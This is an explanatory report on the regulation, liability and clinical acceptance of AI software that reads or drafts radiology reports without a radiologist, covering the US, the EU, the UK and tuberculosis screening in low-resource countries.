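Some newer products write a whole report from the image. The FDA gave breakthrough status to one from Cognita in March 2026 and to Aidoc's First Read by June (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

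Breakthrough status gives a company regular contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell. When Palmer wrote in June, the FDA had authorised none of these tools, although some practices were using them in approved research studies. The tools draft reports, and a radiologist edits and approves each one.

AI systems that draft radiology reports are difficult to test because a draft can mention any of thousands of findings. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. An autonomous version would be just as difficult to test, and no radiologist would be there to catch errors the tests missed.

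Companies can get clearance more easily when they make narrower claims for a product. In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, which uses a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The company had asked only for permission to mark suspected abnormalities for the person reading the scan.

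### What the European Union requires

EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Diagnostic software is in class IIa by default, but moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Oxipit's chest X-ray software is in class IIb, according to Nash and colleagues. A missed lung cancer can kill, so a developer should not assume that IIb will always be enough. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in any class above I before the company can sell it.

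Vara's certificate covers 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). But a certificate allows the software to be sold and does not oblige, or even permit, every hospital to use it without a radiologist. A 2013 EU directive on radiation makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so a hospital needs legal advice on its national rules as well as a certified product.

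The AI Act adds duties for companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It classes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

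This duty does not appear to ban autonomous results. The Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A rule-out system could plausibly comply if it had automatic shutdown, audits and a way to ask for a human reading, but a service that nobody monitors probably could not.

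The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed these high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date and describes a grace period for products already on the market. Those products generally have to comply only after a significant change in their design, so the software Oxipit and Vara sell today may stay outside the duties for some time.

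The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for automation or convenience. Diagnostic software is probably unaffected, because it is itself the regulated device and not a component of one.

The rules may change again before 2028. The European Parliament wanted a single approval process for medical devices, but the Council insisted on keeping both sets of requirements, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body. The regulation still lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already protects people equally well. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

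### Why UK hospitals cannot leave an X-ray unread

The UK's rules on medical radiation, known as IR(ME)R, require each imaging study to have a named referrer, practitioner and operator. According to Nash and colleagues, a human operator must also sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal. The report must include a clinical evaluation that takes account of why the doctor asked for the scan. Software that receives only the image cannot provide this evaluation.

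These rules cover ionising radiation, which is used in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They don't apply to MRI, ultrasound or photographs of the retina, where the obstacles are device approval, data protection and screening policy. Autonomous results would therefore be legally easier to introduce in the UK for retinal photographs than for chest X-rays.

Data protection law applies to every kind of scan. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and Nash and colleagues count a diagnosis as such a decision. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces this article and relaxes the rules for many decisions, but it keeps strict conditions for those based on health data, such as explicit consent or a basis in law together with a substantial public interest. People must also be able to obtain human intervention and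 contest the decision. Article 22 still applies in the EU, with similar conditions for health data.

The software's result may count as an automated decision even if a doctor formally makes the diagnosis. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A court could apply the same reasoning when a doctor forwards the software's "normal" result without looking at the scan.

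Opt-outs also reduce the time that autonomy saves. Suppose a system clears 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays, leaving 6,000 for radiologists. If 30% of patients opt out, radiologists have to read 7,200, and the saving falls from 40% to 28%. The hospital therefore needs to know the opt-out rate before it plans staffing. It also has to record each patient's choice where the software can check it.

### Building a service on a general-purpose model

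Under device law, the manufacturer is whoever puts a product on the market under its own name for a medical purpose. A developer who sends scans to a general-purpose model and shows the answer to patients is therefore usually the manufacturer, while the company behind the model supplies a component. The manufacturer has to prove that the whole system is safe, including a model it cannot inspect.

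The AI Act leads to the same result. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The original company must then cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that forbids medical use in its terms can therefore leave a developer who adapts its system with the full legal duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them.

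In late 2025, the terms of three large AI companies barred services from sending patients diagnoses that no clinician had checked. OpenAI's usage policies barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic required a qualified professional to review healthcare advice before it reached a consumer. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred use in clinical practice and any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The companies revise these terms often and negotiate separate contracts with large customers, so a developer needs written permission for the specific use under the current terms.

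A developer can avoid a company's terms of service by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though the model's licence may have conditions too. Running the model locally also prevents anyone else from changing it. This matters because a regulator authorises a particular version, and if a provider replaces that version without notice, patients receive results from an unapproved system.

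EU device law exempts software that a hospital builds for its own patients from CE marking if the hospital meets several conditions. It has to document the design and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it must not pass the software to another organisation. The hospital still needs evidence that the software works.

### Who answers for a wrong result

Nash and colleagues write that no established framework assigns responsibility for AI errors. The instructions for most radiology AI make the health professional responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the scan. Some people want to hold the manufacturer responsible for errors, while others want to hold the hospital that chose the software responsible. Nash and colleagues expect future court cases to settle much of this.

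Existing principles of negligence and product liability still give some guidance. The table shows where responsibility would probably fall.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The software misses far more disease than its labelling states | The manufacturer |
| The clinic sends patients with symptoms to software meant for routine check-ups | The clinic |
| An alarm shows that the software has drifted, and the clinic keeps using it | The clinic, and the manufacturer if it knew |
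| A doctor ignores persistent symptoms because the result was normal | The referring doctor |
| The software works as labelled and misses a case anyway | Possibly nobody |

The last row describes the most common error. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with disease in its trial and still met the FDA's targets. A patient whose disease it missed would struggle to show that the device was defective, because it performed as the manufacturer had stated, or that the clinic was careless, because the clinic followed the instructions. If a doctor had read the photographs, a court could have asked whether a competent doctor would have seen the disease.

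In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it, for example by carrying medical liability insurance. The company that made IDx-DR said it had such insurance and took responsibility for the device's errors. This arrangement gives patients someone to claim from and gives the manufacturer a financial reason to keep errors low.

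Before a clinic releases its first autonomous result, it needs a contract with the manufacturer that states who pays for harm from missed diagnoses and false alarms, because the manufacturer may not have accepted liability for either. It also needs written confirmation from its insurer that the policy covers results no clinician has read, since the insurer may have priced the policy assuming that a radiologist reads every scan.

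Patients harmed by a false positive usually have a weaker claim for compensation than patients whose cancer was missed. They are seldom compensated for an unnecessary appointment and a week of worry, but they might be for a serious complication from an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor who recommended the biopsy would then be involved in the claim too, because they had a chance to question the software's result.

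A new EU product liability directive, which is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person shows that it is likely. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so it would not cover most false alarms. A company can't use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person.

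In the US, a patient's right to sue can depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance does not generally block claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that full premarket approval blocks most of them. Neither decision dealt with De Novo, the route IDx-DR took.

A clinic or app company is also unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming a chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. The case involved a small sum and no medical harm, but the same reasoning would apply to a clinic that gives a patient a chatbot's reading of a scan.

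In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the American College of Radiology warned that looser review before sale would shift responsibility for verifying the software to clinics. US payers don't reimburse that work, and small practices would have to rely on the manufacturers' assurances. The college also feared that courts might change their view of the standard of care, which would make doctors' liability less predictable.

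### Radiologists' objections to autonomy

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA, asking it not to create a route for autonomous radiology AI yet (summarised in Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that algorithms often perform poorly on new groups of patients, that scanners and imaging protocols vary too much, and that nobody had a reliable way to check performance over time. They wanted proof that software would be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, including at using context and detecting unexpected findings. They also wanted supervised AI to build up a record first.

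The societies did accept one autonomous use. Software could look for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis, in scans that patients had for other reasons, and send the results to their doctors. A radiologist would still read the scan, so a miss by the software would leave the patient no worse off. But people scanned for an injury could receive false alarms about diseases nobody had suspected.

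Their position has softened a little since then. In January 2024 the two societies and their counterparts in Europe, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement that includes methods for judging whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. This implies that a tool might qualify. The American College of Radiology has moved less. Its February 2026 letter on the petition still describes the role of these devices as supporting expert judgement, not replacing it, and asks that their main users be able to interpret the images without help.

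Radiologists have an interest in keeping this work, but their technical objections have held up well. Software has lost accuracy when moved from the laboratory to the clinic, and a routine upgrade tripled the recall rate at one site. Their demand that software match the physician is less convincing where radiologists miss a quarter of abnormal X-rays, as in the Danish reports, or take a month to read them.

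The case for requiring a radiologist's check is even weaker where there is no radiologist. Tuberculosis programmes in Tanzania and similar countries use software to read chest X-rays because they lack trained readers. Brown and Yamoah cite a practical guide from the Stop TB Partnership in which replacing human interpretation is the stated purpose, and one product can run in remote places without an internet connection. If a radiologist had to check every scan, these patients' X-rays would not be read at all.

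The argument is strongest for tuberculosis, since a laboratory test follows a positive X-ray and the WHO has evaluated the software. It is much weaker for a chatbot that reads any scan and has no follow-up test. Brown and Yamoah themselves cite a 2024 warning from the global health organisation PATH that the field was not ready for fully autonomous diagnosis without robust oversight.

Legal protection is also weakest where the case for autonomous AI diagnosis is strongest. As of 2024, seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation in place, according to research that Brown and Yamoah cite. Brown and Yamoah don't ask programmes using autonomous AI there to stop, but they want them to provide a way to reach a human reader. They also want staff to tell patients, before they consent, that software is making the assessment, and to explain the result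 in a form that suits the patient's language and literacy. Staff could tell patients about the software in one spoken sentence at the X-ray machine.
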